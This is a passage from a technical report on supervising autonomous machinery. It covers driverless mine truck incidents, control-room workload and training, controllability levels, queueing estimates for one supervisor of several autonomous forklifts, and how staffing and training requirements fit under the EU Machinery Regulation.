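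In 18 cases, a manned vehicle entered the path of a driverless truck and made it brake. Seven of these ended in a collision. Ten summaries describe trucks sliding on wet roads. In two cases, a driverless truck lost control after rain and hit another driverless truck.

The screens in manned vehicles are meant to prevent such encounters, but they can also contribute to them. One driver was looking at a screen between the front seats and stopped about four metres from a truck. Another misread a truck's position on the map at night, with a light tower shining into the windscreen, and stopped three metres away.

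A third driver passed less than ten metres in front of a turning truck and neither stopped nor reported it. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect that the driver trusted the truck to brake. The truck did brake, but it might not have managed to on a wet road. The summary does not include the driver's own explanation, so this is a plausible guess. If it is right, automation bias also affects people who have never been inside the control room.

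SafetyLine's late-2025 advice for Western Australian mines, *Reportable incidents*, names vehicle interactions as a leading factor in high-potential incidents, but it covers manned and driverless vehicles together.

### The water cart, 2014

One night in August 2014, a controller at Jimblebar directed a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection and drive around a loop, so that it would end up under an excavator's bucket. A water cart was coming the other way. Its driver did not know the truck was about to turn, saw it too late and tried to swerve. The collision badly damaged the truck and slightly injured the driver.

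WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* explains that the intersection and the loop existed in the control system but not on the ground. Nobody had put up signs, marked the junction or told the crews what it was for. The truck detected the water cart, but at about 40 kilometres an hour it could not stop in time. The cart had a screen showing the truck's path, but the driver was not fully aware of what it showed.

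The controller's order was routine, and closer attention to the screen would probably not have helped. At 40 kilometres an hour a truck covers 11 metres a second, which leaves almost no time to notice a conflict and intervene. A rule could have prevented the collision by requiring that a crew mark a new road and the controller announce it by radio before anyone released it in the system. WorkSafe WA criticised the process for planning and assigning roads. Mines in the state later introduced trucks that predict where manned vehicles are heading and slow down earlier.

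### Two trucks that moved off, 2019

The second case began in December 2019, when a trailer that provided wireless coverage at an open pit failed and two driverless trucks stopped. The mine sent two workers to drive them away by hand.

The trucks were still connected, but they had stopped because manned vehicles nearby had dropped off the network and the system kept a virtual safety bubble around those vehicles. The people involved believed that the trucks themselves had lost their connection and could not restart. According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286*, someone gave instructions to deactivate the manned vehicles. When the last one was deactivated, its bubble disappeared, and the trucks sounded their horns twice and resumed their last command. One worker got into a cab and took control. The other stepped out of the way as the second truck drove past.

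The trucks had been in "exception" mode, in which they stand still with the brakes on but can start again by themselves. A truck is safe to approach only in "suspended" mode. Lights on the truck show its mode, but neither worker had checked them. Earlier network faults may have made such stops seem harmless. The trucks did not detect that someone was about to board.

Better training on modes would have helped, but it would be a weak safeguard alone because, from the ground, a truck that will stay put looks much like one waiting to leave, except for a light. WorkSafe WA (2021) asked mines to define safe states recognisable in the field and to keep workers away from trucks without adequate controls. It also asked for robust networks, and suggested that mines consider moving stranded trucks by remote control or having them follow another vehicle. Either method could spare people from boarding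 a truck whose state they have misjudged.

### Twenty-five trucks and a radio

The incident reports contain little about the controllers. For *Skills development and training of future workers in mining automation control rooms* (2021), Chirgwin observed seven control rooms at four companies over six years, interviewed more than 100 people and worked as a controller for five months. Pascoe's doctoral thesis, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), compared the causes of incidents with the experiences of people who worked with the trucks.

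One controller told Pascoe that each controller looked after 25 trucks on average, with one builder's help, and also planned the trucks' work. At a manned mine, 40 drivers could think for themselves. The controller called the new job "relentless". If each of the 25 trucks needed two minutes of attention an hour, the controller would spend 50 minutes of every hour on them, not counting radio calls.

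Chirgwin identified 232 tasks in running a fleet. The controller had a part in 122 and was directly responsible for 52, while no other role was responsible for more than 17. Task counts do not measure effort, but Chirgwin also saw controllers taking some action every few minutes, often while doing something else. They received several radio calls an hour, and the callers could not tell whether the controller was already busy. Haight and Burgess-Limerick watched one controller receive a second call while still using the software to deal with the first, and the controller then had to ask the caller to repeat the request.

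It was not unusual for a controller to work six hours, and sometimes a whole 12-hour shift, without a break, even to use the toilet. Often nobody was available to take over. Several controllers fell asleep at their desks, although their employers provided sleep pods.

Controllers who had worked with manned fleets expected automation to make the job easier, but told Chirgwin that it had increased their workload. This is partly because they now do some of the thinking that drivers used to do, and running manned and driverless trucks together adds more work. Employers could remove some of the other tasks without changing the trucks. For example, controllers had to write reports on events that the system had already recorded, and companies also had them monitor things such as tyres, weather and creek levels.

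Of the 50 controllers in Chirgwin's study, 38 reported health problems, ranging from migraines to diabetes. Chirgwin had no comparison group and did not claim that the job caused these problems. The study also relied on informal interviews by someone who had done the work, and it used no standard measure of workload. However, Haight and Burgess-Limerick heard a similar account on their own visits, including from a trainer who said that "burn-out is a big thing". Most of Chirgwin's controllers still liked their job.

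These controllers have too much to do, so the vigilance experiments, which studied people with too little to do, are a poor guide to their work. The danger is closer to the one at Wilpinjong, where the trainee was busy with another machine.

### What controllers need to know

A controller has to know what mode each truck is in and what will make it change. At one mine, a driver who was calibrating a truck accidentally switched it to manual, and 15 seconds later the truck drove up a windrow. In another case, a worker started a stranded truck and drove it up a ramp into the path of a second one. The stranded truck was not yet broadcasting its position, and nothing in the cab indicated this. A controller who knew about the delay could have held the other truck back.

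When planning routes, the controller or builder has to consider the trucks and also anyone nearby who would be surprised by a change. At Jimblebar, lanes could switch from one side of an excavator to the other. Although the lane was correct in the model, bulldozer operators who were not watching their screens found trucks coming into the area where they were working.

Knowledge of pit conditions matters most when it rains. Drivers used to slow down and warn one another about slippery stretches. Driverless trucks depend on someone to set a lower speed limit in the system, and a badly placed limit can cause a slide. In the early days at Jimblebar, a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour braked immediately when it reached a 20-kilometre-an-hour zone. The controller therefore has to know both where the road is wet and where a truck can safely slow down.

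Recovering from a network failure requires all of these skills. A truck that loses its connection stops at once, and at Jimblebar trucks often left their lanes when this happened. At Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine in 2019, a reversing truck stopped when the connection dropped. When coverage returned, its laser scanner detected a parked truck behind it and the truck did not move at first, but it then reversed into the parked truck. The company's chief executive said that the autonomous system had not failed. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues find this hard to accept, since some kind of communication error had clearly occurred. The collision shows why a controller needs to check what every truck is about to do before letting the fleet resume.

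Most controllers learned the job informally. Manufacturers taught them the software, and colleagues taught them the rest, passing on their own habits and gaps in knowledge. Some experienced controllers waited two or three months for any training on the system. Companies were reluctant to release people for courses because production would suffer, and the shortage of controllers made them more reluctant. Australia had no nationally recognised training for the role until about the time Chirgwin's study ended.

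A mine in Chile selected and trained its controllers more systematically. It interviewed more than 200 employees and chose 80, considering their trust in automation, interest in the technology and willingness to retrain. They practised in simulators and learned to recognise trouble early enough to stop the trucks. Their certification levels were based on simulator hours. Haight and Burgess-Limerick do not report how these controllers performed afterwards. Simulator hours measure skill only indirectly, but they guarantee some practice with rare events.

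### Do controllers need to have worked in the pit?

Chirgwin cites an earlier guide to mine control, which recommended that controllers have field experience and the standing of a senior supervisor. The case for experience is that controllers get much of their information from other people's descriptions. Someone who has driven a loaded truck down a wet ramp knows what to ask when a grader operator reports that the road is "a bit greasy". Burgess-Limerick and colleagues add that controllers with little field experience find it harder to build a good rapport with field crews.

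However, driving a truck does not teach anyone how the software assigns lanes or why a truck enters exception mode. Strictly requiring field experience would also shrink the pool of candidates for an occupation already short of people. None of these studies compares how controllers perform with and without field experience, so the case for requiring it rests on professional judgement.

The supply of experienced people is also shrinking. All 78 trucks at Hancock Iron Ore's Roy Hill mine were driverless by late 2025, according to the magazine Mine. The mine's future controllers cannot start by driving a haul truck there. Bainbridge's worry about the generation that follows the manual operators applies here too.

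Rotating staff between the field and the control room may work better than requiring past experience. AusIMM's *Mine monitoring or control* describes the option of rotating field supervisors through the controller's job. Haight and Burgess-Limerick saw a related arrangement at an underground coal mine, where miners alternate between the coal face and the control room. This keeps their knowledge of the mine current, which matters because a pit changes from week to week and experience from five years ago may be misleading. It also gives them a break from the screen. But the mine has to train more people, and further automation will leave fewer field jobs to rotate into.

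### Moving the control room to the city

Controllers once watched the mine directly. AusIMM's *Mine monitoring and control* describes a Western Australian iron ore mine in 1982 where the controller had only binoculars and a hand-held radio, and sat on a hill above the dumping areas to see every truck unload. Companies usually ran driverless fleets from a control room at the mine at first, but they have increasingly moved controllers to city centres, sometimes hundreds of kilometres away.

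Controllers in the city first lose casual information. At the mine, they can walk outside and see that it is raining, or hear from a crew at lunch that a ramp is breaking up, but in the city they learn these things only if somebody thinks to tell them. Supervisors of remote underground loaders similarly cannot feel how rough the road is, and Haight and Burgess-Limerick heard that they may let the machines drive fast enough to need more maintenance. One mine kept its loader control room underground to make it easier to communicate with the crews.

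Chirgwin returned to one operation six years after its driverless trucks started work and found that controllers also appeared to have lost some of their decision rights because of the move to the city. This loss could matter more than the distance for a supervisor who may need to stop a fleet at short notice.

Moving control rooms to cities helps recruitment, because people can become controllers without flying to a remote camp for every roster. Breaks seemed to improve in the city control rooms, although most crews were still understaffed. But controllers who used to live a few minutes from work now commuted more than half an hour each way, mostly by car, and travelled home after a 12-hour shift.

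No study has compared the incident rates of on-site and city control rooms. A company that moves its controllers to a city can still leave some of the work at the mine. Several operations already have an in-field builder, who could check each new road before the controller uses it and report when the surface changes.

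## Writing the supervisor into a machine's requirements

Many mining companies seem to have learned what a controller's job involves only after the driverless trucks had arrived, when the software and staffing were already hard to change. Two proposals would settle more of that job during design. One, from Tampere University in Finland, grades how well a machine and its supervisor can together prevent a particular harm. The other, human systems integration, treats the number of people, their skills and their training as part of the system engineers are building.

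The two proposals help a manufacturer turn the question of how many forklifts one person can supervise into an operational requirement, though neither gives a number. An operational requirement is a testable statement of the conditions, people, staffing and performance that a machine needs for safe use.

### Levels of controllability

ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, defines "controllability" as the ability of the people involved to avoid harm by reacting in time. This definition suits a driver who is actively steering, but a supervisor may be looking at a different machine when something goes wrong.

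Marea de Koning, who studied off-road machines at Tampere, redefined controllability with three colleagues. In *Safety and Highly Automated Machinery* (2025), de Koning describes it as the machine's ability to prevent harm through timely reactions and the supervisor's "event-based intervention", which means stepping in when something happens instead of controlling the machine continuously. The method has five levels of controllability, based on how aware the machine is of the hazard, from fully aware to completely unaware, and how well it can decide and respond compared with the time a person would need to react.

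The two factors are enough to sort the hazards of an autonomous forklift, although De Koning's summary does not define each level. If the truck detects a pedestrian and brakes within a fraction of a second, it needs no help, because no supervisor could react as fast. If it senses that its load has shifted but cannot determine whether it is safe to continue, it can stop and call a supervisor, who then has time to look.

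The dangerous case is a detector that misses a person lying on the floor. The truck sends no alert, and the harm is seconds away. A supervisor adds almost nothing here, so the manufacturer needs another sensor, a lower speed or a fence. A slow oil leak that the truck cannot sense leaves time for someone to find it by inspecting the aisles every few hours, which nobody can do from a desk.

This is more useful for safety than grading the machine as a whole. AEM's *Levels of Autonomy for Non-Road Equipment* (2025), from a North American trade group for equipment makers, grades machines by how much they do themselves and what the operator still does. Two forklifts could be at the same level even if only one had a rear scanner.

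The Tampere researchers also propose a "safety reasoning module". An ordinary safety function gives a fixed response, such as stopping the machine when someone breaks a light beam. The module would assess risk from sensor data while the machine is running and select a safety function to match. In *Technical design requirements of a safety reasoning module for run-time risk reduction* (2025), De Koning, Minav and Ghabcheloo examined whether this was feasible for a tree harvester that feeds logs automatically while a supervisor inspects the stems from the cabin. The module would have to stop the process within half a second of detecting danger, according to Tampere University's *Conceptual safety system could protect humans when working with automated machines* (2025). De Koning and colleagues concluded that existing hardware and software might not reduce the risk enough.

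That negative result concerns the module and does not test the five levels. Hygiène & sécurité du travail's *SIAS : sécurité des systèmes industriels automatisés* (2025), a report on the conference where de Koning presented the levels, describes the method as a conceptual framework. De Koning acknowledges that the method's effectiveness in safety design is still an open question. It would be useful to know whether two engineers independently rating the same hazard choose the same level, and whether the ratings predict which hazards lead to accidents.

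To rate a machine's awareness, the manufacturer must also know what the machine's detector misses. If the detector uses a trained neural network, the manufacturer knows this only for the situations it has tested. An engineer could rate the forklift as fully aware of pedestrians because nobody thought to test it with a person crouching behind a pallet.

Tampere University's *Advancing the safety of AI-driven machinery requires closer collaboration with humans* (2024) reported de Koning's view that relying on human intervention in autonomous machinery is impractical, for reasons including boredom, confusion and automation bias. A year later, the university's *Marea de Koning* (2025) reported that human oversight was still necessary, at least for now. The two positions are compatible if designers rely on the supervisor only for events that develop slowly, which the levels should help them identify.

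### Human systems integration

Human systems integration began in the defence industry. The US Department of Defense requires its programme managers to analyse tasks and human errors, test designs with users and develop a training strategy. NASA and the US rail regulator have similar approaches. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues adapted the method to mining, with six domains:

- Staffing: how many people the system needs, and in what roles
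- Personnel: what kind of people can fill those roles, and how to select them
- Training: what they have to learn, and how to check that they have learned it and still remember it
- Human factors engineering: how to fit displays, controls and tasks to people's abilities
- Safety: what could injure someone, including cases where every component works as designed
- Health: what the job does to the people who do it, including stress and long hours of sitting

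The domains affect one another. Giving each supervisor more trucks increases workload, which may make the job less healthy and restrict it to more experienced people. A clearer screen may shorten training. Engineers who choose the screen first, and leave staffing and training to the customer, cannot make these trade-offs.

The manufacturer therefore starts before there is a design, by describing what people will do in the system, who they are likely to be and what conditions they will face. From this it derives requirements for information, controls, communication, selection and training. Users then try prototypes, and a final validation checks every requirement in realistic scenarios. Nunoo's *Assessment of Interface for Remote Supervision of Autonomous Agricultural Machines* (2025) reports one such trial, which compared two screen designs for usability and situation awareness.

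Burgess-Limerick and colleagues want mines to demand a human systems integration plan from any company that offers them new technology. The plan would list the activities, the people responsible and the dates, and describe experience with earlier systems. A warehouse company could ask a forklift manufacturer for the same thing, though a small customer has little influence over a product already on sale.

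For the safety domain, they recommend adding a method called systems-theoretic process analysis, which treats safety as keeping a system under control instead of only preventing components from failing. It suits accidents in which nothing has broken, like the one in which two driverless trucks moved off after someone deactivated the vehicles near them. *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining* compared the method with three others in case studies that included driverless haulage.

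The best example of the approach is the Northparkes mine in Australia, where operators fill the bucket of an underground loader by remote control and the loader then drives to the dump and back by itself. The mine left many decisions to its production crews, who found that one person could control four loaders but that this was too tiring, and settled on three.

The operators also kept a list of problems and wishes for the designers. When loaders kept hitting the walls under remote control, the designers used the existing laser scanners to show how close the walls were and to brake if necessary. They also removed many of the fault alarms. Operators had to acknowledge each one, and at least one operator had become so used to them that they failed to react to a critical error.

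An engineer could hardly have discovered all this from a specification. But Northparkes found the right number of loaders only after it had started using them, so the case supports adjusting the staffing later at least as much as setting it at the start. The case also covers a single mine with no comparison site, and Burgess-Limerick and a co-author of the white paper helped to write the case study. NASA and others expect the method to improve safety and shorten training, but Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report no measurements of either.

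### One supervisor and twelve forklifts

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a fleet of 12 autonomous forklifts with one supervisor's desk. The trucks share their aisles with people on foot. A truck that cannot continue stops and alerts the supervisor. Under EU law, the supervisor may only stop the truck, start it or send it to a safe position. The desk has no remote driving mode, so a trained driver on the warehouse floor recovers trucks that are stuck.

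The manufacturer begins with the tasks that are left for the supervisor.

| Task | Skill it needs | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a stopped truck may restart | Working out what the truck reacted to, and recognising when the camera view is not good enough | Staged stops, some with a person partly hidden from the camera |
| Choose which call to answer first | Judging which delay could do harm | Three calls at once, one from a truck across a fire exit |
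| Notice a fault that the truck does not report | Knowing how the truck normally behaves and what its detector misses | Unannounced faults without alerts, late in a watch of normal length |
| Send a truck to a safe position | Knowing which positions are free and when a faulty scanner rules out the order | Simulated faults, some of which make the order unavailable |
| Send the floor driver to a truck | Describing the fault, the place and the truck's mode clearly | A radio exercise in which the driver has to say whether the truck could move |
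| Hand over to the next supervisor | Summarising what is unusual about each truck | Questions to the incoming supervisor about the state of the fleet |

The supervisor's instructions have to be more specific than "watch the trucks". In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave participants 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clear account of their role and of what the AI could do. A forklift manufacturer could ask the supervisor to view one truck's sensor picture every half-hour, compare it with the camera view and report any difference. This check is short and has a clear end, and it might reveal a dirty sensor.

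The truck must also show clearly which mode it is in. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) argues that an intervention should be temporary and that users should see clearly when the automation has taken over again. A floor driver about to climb onto a truck needs to know this to stay safe.

### How long a stopped truck waits

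The supervisor's load is the share of the time they spend on calls:

load = machines × calls per machine per hour × minutes per call ÷ 60

If each of 12 trucks calls 1.5 times an hour and a call takes two minutes on average, the load is 12 × 1.5 × 2 ÷ 60 = 0.6, so the supervisor is busy for 36 minutes of every hour. Even with the other 24 minutes free, a truck will often call while the supervisor is dealing with another one, because the calls arrive at uneven intervals.

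In the simplest model of a queue with one server, the mean wait before the supervisor turns to a call is:

mean wait = minutes per call × load ÷ (1 − load)

For 12 trucks, the mean wait is 2 × 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or three minutes. For six, the load is 0.3 and the mean wait is about 51 seconds, so halving the fleet cuts the wait by more than two-thirds. The longest waits matter more for safety than the average, and the same model also predicts them.

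| Trucks | Load | Mean wait | 95% of calls wait less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.30 | 51 seconds | 5.1 minutes |
| 8 | 0.40 | 1 minute 20 seconds | 6.9 minutes |
| 10 | 0.50 | 2 minutes | 9.2 minutes |
| 12 | 0.60 | 3 minutes | 12.4 minutes |
| 15 | 0.75 | 6 minutes | 21.7 minutes |

The model assumes that one supervisor is always at the desk and answers calls in the order they arrive. It also assumes that calls come at random, independently of one another and at a constant average rate, even though a waiting truck makes no new calls. The time per call follows an exponential distribution, with many short calls and a few long ones.

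That last simplification makes the model overestimate the wait. If each truck calls 1.5 times per hour of running and never while stopped, the mean wait for 12 trucks falls to about 1.8 minutes.

The other assumptions can make the estimate much too optimistic. If nine calls in ten take one minute and the tenth takes 11 minutes, the average is still two minutes, but the mean wait rises from 3 minutes to 4.9. If a network fault stops all 12 trucks at once, the last one waits 22 minutes. If the supervisor leaves for ten minutes with nobody to take over, about three calls will be waiting when they get back.

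The manufacturer has to measure the number of calls and the time each takes, preferably at several sites, because a warehouse with loose plastic wrap will produce more stops than a tidy one. The manufacturer can also reduce the number of calls. Halving the calls from each truck shortens the wait as much as halving the fleet. Herrmann argues that if people have to intervene routinely, it is better to replace or reconfigure the AI.

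A low load does not prove that the job is tolerable. The model does not account for fatigue, and at Northparkes the crews rejected a fourth loader because of the strain, even though one person could control it. Mining controllers also handle radio calls, reports and planning. If the forklift supervisor has other duties, the manufacturer should count them as calls too.

### Hazards that cannot wait

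For a truck standing in a side aisle, a three-minute wait means some lost production and little else. A truck moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 270 metres in that time. With six trucks, the average wait is 51 seconds, during which a truck at that speed travels 77 metres.

Adding staff or putting urgent alerts first in the queue would not solve this, because the supervisor would still need several seconds to react. If a hazard can injure someone within seconds, the truck has to handle it without the supervisor.

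The manufacturer can use the times for the slowest calls to decide what the supervisor may be responsible for. With six trucks, one call in 20 takes longer than about 8.6 minutes from the alert until the supervisor has finished with it. With 12 trucks, one in 20 takes longer than 15 minutes. In the risk assessment, the manufacturer should therefore rely on the supervisor only to prevent harm that takes longer than this to develop, which in practice mostly means handling problems with trucks that have already stopped safely.

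This also makes de Koning's comparison with human reaction time more realistic. When one person supervises several machines, the relevant time includes the wait in the queue, which is usually much longer than the reaction time.

### Requirements that someone can test

The manufacturer might now decide to sell the desk for six trucks instead of 12 and write the following requirements. The numbers are illustrative.

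- One supervisor handles at most six trucks. The limit depends on the measured number and length of calls, so the manufacturer recalculates it whenever a software update changes either.
- The supervisor turns to 95% of calls within six minutes. The model predicts 5.1 minutes, which leaves a small margin for its errors, and a trial with real users has to confirm it.
- No task requires continuous watching, and nobody is on call for more than two hours without a break and a replacement. Experiments on vigilance strongly support the ban on continuous watching. The two-hour limit is a judgement, so the manufacturer should test people at the end of a two-hour watch.
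- Before training, the supervisor can read the language on the screen and has worked several shifts on the warehouse floor. The evidence for requiring floor experience is weak, and the manufacturer could drop this if people without it do equally well in the tests.
- Training ends when the person passes every test in the table of tasks, first with two trucks and then with six.
- The supervisor practises rare recoveries every three months. In Kluge's experiments, students lost much of a newly learned procedure within two weeks, so the manufacturer should test its own users after a three-month gap before settling on that interval.
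- If nobody answers within ten minutes, the truck stays where it is with its load lowered and calls the floor driver.

Good results on the last day of training can be misleading. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite research suggesting that varied practice and less frequent feedback may make people perform worse during training but remember more afterwards. They also want people to keep practising emergency procedures after first getting them right. A manufacturer that wants to know what supervisors will remember should therefore repeat the final test some weeks later.

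How often the requirement for unanswered calls applies depends on fleet size. The model predicts that a call will wait more than ten minutes about once every 12 hours with six trucks, and about three times every two hours with 12. With 12 trucks, the floor driver, who has no supervisor's desk, would become a second supervisor.

Standing still is not always a safe state either. A truck that stops across a fire exit creates a new hazard, so it should enter the area in front of the exit only if there is room to leave on the other side. It can still break down there, so the floor driver has to be close enough to move it.

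A requirement such as "the supervisor shall remain attentive at all times" does not belong on the list, because nobody can stay attentive for a whole shift and no test could show that someone had.

### Fifty-nine successes in a row

Testing people is expensive because it takes many trials. Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that supervisors correctly refuse to restart a truck in at least 95% of the cases where a person is partly hidden from the camera. If the true rate were exactly 95%, the chance of *n* correct refusals in a row would be 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 refusals and 4.8% for 59. The manufacturer therefore needs 59 successes in 59 independent trials to show 95% reliability with 95% confidence.

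| Reliability to show, with 95% confidence | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.99% | About 30,000 |

Even a supervisor who is right 99% of the time has only a 55% chance of passing such a test, which requires 59 trials without a mistake. A manufacturer that wants to allow for one failure has to plan 93 trials.

The trials also have to be independent. If one person answers 59 staged alerts in an afternoon, the result applies mainly to that person, who will soon be expecting the next one. Giving 59 people one unexpected alert each would be better. If each alert comes at the end of a two-hour watch, the test takes 118 hours of watching, plus the training. To test the refresher interval in the same way, the manufacturer would have to train 59 people and then wait three months.

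Few small manufacturers could afford this for every requirement. They could share the cost through a trade association, or settle for showing 90% reliability with 29 people. They could also change the design so that less depends on the supervisor, which will often be cheapest.

Six trucks together make nine calls an hour. If every call allowed a dangerous mistake, even a supervisor who was right 95% of the time would make one about every two hours. The truck therefore has to protect people when the supervisor's decision is wrong.

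The last row of the table corresponds to one failure in 10,000 demands, the highest failure rate allowed for the most demanding safety functions in the software standards that Adler and Klaes discuss. Nobody is going to run 30,000 trials on supervisors, and there is no reason to think supervisors would pass. This is another reason, besides reaction time, not to give a supervisor a safety function.

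### Where each requirement belongs

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer addresses each requirement in up to three places. It records why the requirement is needed in the risk assessment, enforces as much of it as possible through the design, and tells the customer about the rest in the instructions for use.

| Requirement | Risk assessment | Design | Instructions for use |
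|---|---|---|---|
| Six trucks per supervisor | A limit of the machine, with a seventh truck as foreseeable misuse | The desk refuses a seventh truck | Intended use, with the call rate behind the limit |
| Response time | Time until harm, compared with time until an answer | Alerts, and a display of how long each truck has waited | The staffing that the figure assumes |
| Length of watch | Fatigue as a cause of missed signals | Alerts instead of watching, and a prompt to change over | The longest watch, and the need for a replacement |
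| Entry skills and training | Errors that an untrained person is likely to make | A login that limits orders to trained people | What to teach, how to test it and what counts as a pass |
| Refresher | Loss of skill as a cause of error | A practice mode on the desk, and a login that expires | The interval and the exercises |
| Safe state | Places where standing still is dangerous | Automatic stop, lowered load and a call to the floor driver | How to recover a stranded truck |

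The design column should contain as much as possible. Section 1.1.2(c) of Annex III requires manufacturers to design machinery to prevent abnormal use if such use would create a risk. A short-staffed warehouse will predictably try to connect a seventh truck, and software that blocks the connection is a stronger safeguard than a sentence in the manual. The desk would need an exception for emergencies, such as when an operator has to take over a colleague's trucks long enough to stop them.

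Section 1.2.5 may support the login, because it allows manufacturers to replace a mode selector with another method that restricts certain functions to certain categories of operator. The clause is about control modes and does not mention training, but "supervisors with a current refresher" is a reasonable category. A supervisor whose login has expired should still be able to stop a truck.

Section 1.1.2(b)(iii) puts information about residual risks and any required training last in the order of protective measures. Section 1.7.4.2 lists what the instructions must contain. Points (k) to (m) of its first paragraph cover the residual risks, the protective measures the user must take, and instructions for use and, if necessary, for training operators. Other points require a description of the operators' workstations and of what to do after a breakdown.

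The training should cover the residual risks described in the manual. If the manual says that the rear camera does not show the floor within a metre of the truck, the training should include restarts with something lying there. An instruction such as "Supervisors must be suitably trained" gives the warehouse almost no guidance. The Regulation does not specify how detailed the training instructions have to be, but a manufacturer that has tested its supervisors can include the exercises and pass mark from those tests.

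Under Section 1.7.5, sales literature may not contradict the instructions on health and safety. A brochure that promises "one person, 20 trucks" would be hard to reconcile with a manual that limits one person to six.

### Do such requirements shift the blame?

One objection is that these requirements mainly protect the manufacturer. After an accident, the manufacturer could point out that the supervisor was overseeing seven trucks, was ten minutes over the two-hour limit or had missed a refresher. The more conditions the manual contains, the more likely someone has broken one. The Regulation's definitions seem to help the manufacturer, because "intended use" means use in accordance with the instructions.

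The danger is real, particularly if manufacturers set limits that no customer will keep. For example, a manual could require one supervisor per truck when the fleet is economical only with one supervisor for every six trucks. After any accident, the manufacturer could then blame the customer for exceeding the limit.

But not every limit legally excuses the manufacturer. Understaffing is easy to foresee, so the manufacturer has to plan for it. Nor can the manufacturer justify leaving out a rear scanner on the grounds that a supervisor missed refresher training.

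The Regulation also covers cases where training may not work. Under Article 6(7)(b), a type of machine with a serious inherent risk belongs in the strictest category for conformity assessment if similar serious accidents keep happening, even though the manufacturer says that training could reduce the risk. Repeated "human error" therefore counts as evidence about the machine. Member states have to supply the accident data, which are often poor, and the process is slow.

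Leaving out the requirements would not protect the supervisor either. If the manual does not say how many trucks the desk is designed for, the employer can assign 12, and the supervisor has no written limit to cite when the workload becomes too much. A written limit gives supervisors, safety representatives and labour inspectors a figure to use. They can also ask the manufacturer to justify it, which would be difficult without tests.

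Some of the responsibility belongs to the employer, who has separate duties under workplace health and safety law. The conference report in Hygiène & sécurité du travail describes a German survey on people who bypass protective devices. Where supervisors tolerated bypassing, it was significantly more common and led to more accidents. A manufacturer cannot prevent every decision of that kind through design, so it is fair to tell the employer what safe use depends on.

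The fairest way to limit blame-shifting is to allow a requirement on people only if the manufacturer has shown that ordinary users can meet it under the stated conditions. The two-hour watch would pass if people still answered correctly at the end. A duty to check the rear camera before any of six trucks reverses would fail, and the manufacturer would have to revise the design.
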